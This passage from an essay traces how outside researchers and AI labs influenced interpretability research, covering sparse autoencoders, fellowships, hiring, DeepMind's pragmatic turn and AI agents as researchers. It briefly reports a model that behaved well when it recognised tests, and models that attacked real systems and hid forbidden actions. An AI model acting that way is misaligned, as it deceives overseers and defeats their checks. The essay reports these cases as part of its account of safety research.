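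Order of publication also doesn't show who influenced whom. Anthropic published its SAE work three weeks after Cunningham's team, which is far too soon for it to have copied them. The best explanation for such near-ties is that earlier results had made the next step clear. Once researchers had shown that subtracting one set of average activations from another gives a usable direction, and that fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model broadly malicious, someone was going to look for a direction that produces the malicious behavior.

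Acknowledgements are better evidence of influence than publication dates. Anthropic credits Dunefsky and colleagues for the logic of its attribution graphs, which is strong evidence of outside influence, although their project began with a suggestion from Anthropic. Work on the logit lens and its variants similarly moved back and forth, from a blogger to Anthropic, then to outsiders, and then to Ayonrinde and Lindsey in Anthropic's fellowship. By 28 November 2026, there were so many variants that mischief (2026) drew a family tree of them in *the logit lens zoo*. MATS keeps a table to help researchers choose one.

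Independent researchers have often published a small-scale version of an idea, usually months before the labs. It is much harder to find an idea that the labs would not have reached without them.

### How far outside is "outside"

Nanda has worked at Google DeepMind for most of the period in the table. He also co-authored the outside work on five of the eleven ideas (transcoders, Matryoshka autoencoders, the refusal direction, emergent misalignment and crosscoders). If projects mentored by a lab employee count as lab projects, outsiders can be credited with considerably fewer of the ideas.

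Fellows' papers can still count as independent research, because the fellows ran the experiments, charities usually paid for them, and the work didn't need Google's resources. But mentors choose which fellows to accept and have a large say in which questions they spend three months on, so a fellow's paper partly reflects what an experienced lab researcher already thought was promising. The logit lens, the first SAE work and Chalnev's autoencoder are better evidence of what people do without that guidance.

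Anthropic's programme is tied even more closely to the company, which proposes the ideas and publishes some of the results in its own research notes. For example, the June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates* included the fellows' work on turn-averaged SAEs, along with a request that readers treat such results like preliminary findings a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

#### From fellow to employee

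At least three of the 27 authors on Anthropic's March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, by Lindsey and colleagues, came from independent research. Hoagy Cunningham was one of five authors on the 2023 SAE paper, Callum McDougall founded the training programme ARENA, and Wes Gurnee co-supervised the refusal project at MATS.

In July 2026 the list for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* had 16 names, all under Anthropic. At least five had earlier worked on outside or fellowship projects:

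- Wes Gurnee, now one of the two lead authors
- Mateusz Piotrowski, who helped write circuit-tracer as an Anthropic fellow
- Runjin Chen, who led the work on persona vectors as an Anthropic fellow
- Anna Soligo, who found the shared direction for emergent misalignment
- Subhash Kantamneni, who led the MATS project that found SAE probes disappointing

The share rose from about a tenth to about a third. These are minimum counts, since others on the lists may have started outside too, and two papers are a small sample. Google DeepMind's interpretability team is a clearer case. The December 2025 post announcing its change of strategy has eight authors, and five of them (Nanda, Arthur Conmy, Bilal Chughtai, Josh Engels and McDougall) had done outside or fellowship work before.

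Anthropic says it has hired over 35 percent of past fellows. If that rate applied to all of the more than 200 people who have taken part, it would mean at least 70 hires. But Anthropic has an interest in presenting the programme as a route into a job, and the percentage doesn't show how many fellows it would have hired anyway. This matters because in ARENA's mid-2026 course, everyone who had a full-time job in AI safety by the end had received the offer before the course began.

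Labs hire people who trained in outside research, so the labs' record is partly a result of that training. Hiring also removes people from outside research just as they become good at it. Kantamneni, for example, moved to Anthropic, though nothing suggests that the move changed his views on SAEs. If the outside community keeps losing its experienced members, it will depend on lab staff as mentors.

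### Who decides what is worth studying

In December 2022 Nanda, who had left Anthropic and not yet joined DeepMind, began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. He aimed the series at newcomers and grouped the problems by area, such as tiny language models, algorithmic tasks, superposition and training dynamics. It's hard to know how many projects the series prompted, but much of the 2023 work outside the labs was the kind he recommended, such as studies of networks trained on group operations.

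The next widely shared list, by Sharkey and colleagues in January 2025, had three authors listed under Anthropic and two under Google DeepMind. Most of the others were at universities, non-profits and start-ups, including Rumbelow, by then at Leap Laboratories. Outsiders therefore still had a large part in writing down the field's questions, though not necessarily in choosing what people worked on.

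#### The rush into sparse autoencoders

After October 2023 a large part of the field turned to SAEs. Outsiders had published the method first, but Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* seems to have started the rush. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his colleagues at DeepMind date their own involvement from that paper. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs and concluded that they had learned little in the first six months about whether the method could do what they hoped. They had been measuring how well an SAE rebuilt activations at a given sparsity, but could not say how much a better score mattered.

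Grant-funded researchers and fellows did much the same, and for a while a new SAE variant was an obvious project for a three-month fellowship. One commenter on the DeepMind post, who had left interpretability out of a list of open safety problems in 2021, blamed the community's "genius worship culture" and called the outcome foreseeable. The criticism is harsh, since the same community also produced much of the evidence against SAEs, but ideas did spread faster once a prestigious lab had endorsed them.

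#### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

DeepMind's answer was to tie each project to a proxy task, a measurable test chosen so that success would count as progress towards a real safety goal, and then to start with the simplest method that might work.

Their main example comes from Anthropic, which ran its usual alignment tests before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When a team under Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods. The vector is closely related to those that MATS teams had published two years earlier.

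DeepMind's researchers acknowledged how much they were giving up. They wrote that complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach, though they would not call it useless. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarised Nanda as believing that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

Critics disagreed about what would be lost. One commenter argued that nobody can predict the uses of the most important breakthroughs, and asked how Newton or Darwin would have fared if they had considered only plans that would be useful within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps, and that people can greatly reduce the risk from AI without understanding intelligence from first principles.

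In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh raises a separate objection: pragmatic interpretability tries to judge research both by how well it helps us understand a model and by how much it improves a safety measure, but in practice the second standard takes over. A team that studies activations has to do extra work and then beat methods that ignore the model's internals. Research that teaches something but doesn't beat those methods would stop. His example is the natural language autoencoder, which can describe thoughts that an activation doesn't contain and can't show which part of the activation led to the description.

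That warning is fair about funding and careers, but it overstates the conflict. Kantamneni and colleagues learned something about SAEs by testing them on a practical task, because the SAE features failed where the theory predicted success. Researchers had just made the opposite mistake, spending years improving a measure that nobody can interpret.

Another commenter thought proxy tasks especially suited a large lab, which has the resources to work through a series of them. Independent researchers can borrow the proxy tasks, but they often can't run them on the models that matter. They may do better with the patient work that the labs have dropped. That work would need funders who don't simply follow the labs, but the Long-Term Future Fund had already raised its bar for funding interpretability because others were now paying for it.

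#### Anthropic's priorities and OpenAI's contractor

Anthropic had been the main home of the ambitious programme. Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the company's interpretability team had changed its priorities substantially over the past year. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new basic research on how models think and generalise.

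He gives several reasons. Reading what a model writes is becoming a weaker check because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported a similar decline for GPT-6 Astra. Models have also attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs people who can work out why.

None of this seems to be a response to outside research. The pressures Lindsey describes come from the company's own models and incidents, which most outsiders can't study. DeepMind did credit academics and the safety community with helping it reach its conclusions, and it cited a MATS project and a Stanford benchmark when it earlier moved away from SAEs. Outsiders seem to have influenced when the labs gave up on a method more than what the labs did next.

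OpenAI has instead brought outsiders in. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, the start-up where Nick Cammarata now works. The assessors can get access to model checkpoints, source code and training data, something the people described in earlier sections never had.

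Goodfire's researchers will study the internals of models during training, to monitor and debug the runs. Their main audience is OpenAI's staff, although they will also publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the help but thinks, probably rightly, that this looks a lot like contract work. Apollo's arrangement is closer to an outside check. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable.

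The deal followed talks about OpenAI buying Goodfire. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches over the summer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Mowshowitz relays that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could do more on its own.

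Goodfire is hard to classify as either a lab insider or an independent. Anthropic is one of its backers, OpenAI is a client, and Goodfire says its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Cammarata left OpenAI, and his outside work then attracted OpenAI's chief executive. A volunteer with the same idea but no history at OpenAI would have had a harder time getting a meeting with him.

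So few people are involved that a handful of decisions like these can matter. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that pragmatic interpretability had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers.

### AI agents as competitors and assistants

Volunteers have mostly contributed time, which they spent reproducing results, trying variants and testing claims on models that a lab had no reason to examine. AI agents can now do much of this work.

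In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Fellows have also done much of their best work on small open models with a clear score. But people had already described the ten faults and learned to measure them. Finding that GPT-3 can't repeat a Reddit username is a different sort of task, because nobody had a score for it.

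Agents also let people enter the field who previously could not. In *J-space, open models*, a writer who goes by Elie describes having questions about the Jacobian lens but no expertise in interpretability. He asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to help design experiments, then let it run them on a computing cluster with almost no supervision. Fable also wrote most of the article. Elie says he would never have had time to do the work himself.

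The project extended Anthropic's result to open models. It compared the shape of different models' sets of lens directions, on a scale where 1 is identical. Two fits of the same model scored about 0.997, while different models compared at a similar depth scored about 0.5 to 0.7. This is a hint that the structure is partly shared across models.

Another experiment may have been skewed by its short test passages. Anthropic's comparison of a model's middle layers to a workspace implies that these layers hold ideas, so a small change there should keep affecting the output for many tokens. In six models the effect did seem to level off. In one Qwen model, the effect after 96 tokens was 56% of the effect after 12. But the passages were only 128 tokens long, so the effect after 96 tokens could be measured only for changes made in roughly the first 30, and early positions may behave differently from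 the rest.

With passages of 4,096 tokens, the fraction fell to 0.26, and the effect kept shrinking with distance at every layer instead of levelling off. Other parts of the result held up, including a sharp drop in influence at the deep end of the middle layers, by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 at every distance measured.

Someone without a background in the field could easily have published the first version, since it agreed with the paper that inspired it. The article reports both measurements, so readers can follow how the second corrected the first. As experiments become easier to run, there will be more such results than anyone has time to check, and few people will notice that a 128-token passage can't settle the question. People who have spent years on replications are better placed to notice this than newcomers with a good agent.

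Agents don't remove the advantage of money either. Elie had access to a cluster and Anthropic's fellows have a computing budget, while a volunteer with one gaming graphics card has neither. Cammarata wants researchers to test explanations of neurons and circuits with experiments "at agentic scale". If the field goes that way, a researcher's budget for running agents will matter more relative to their free time.
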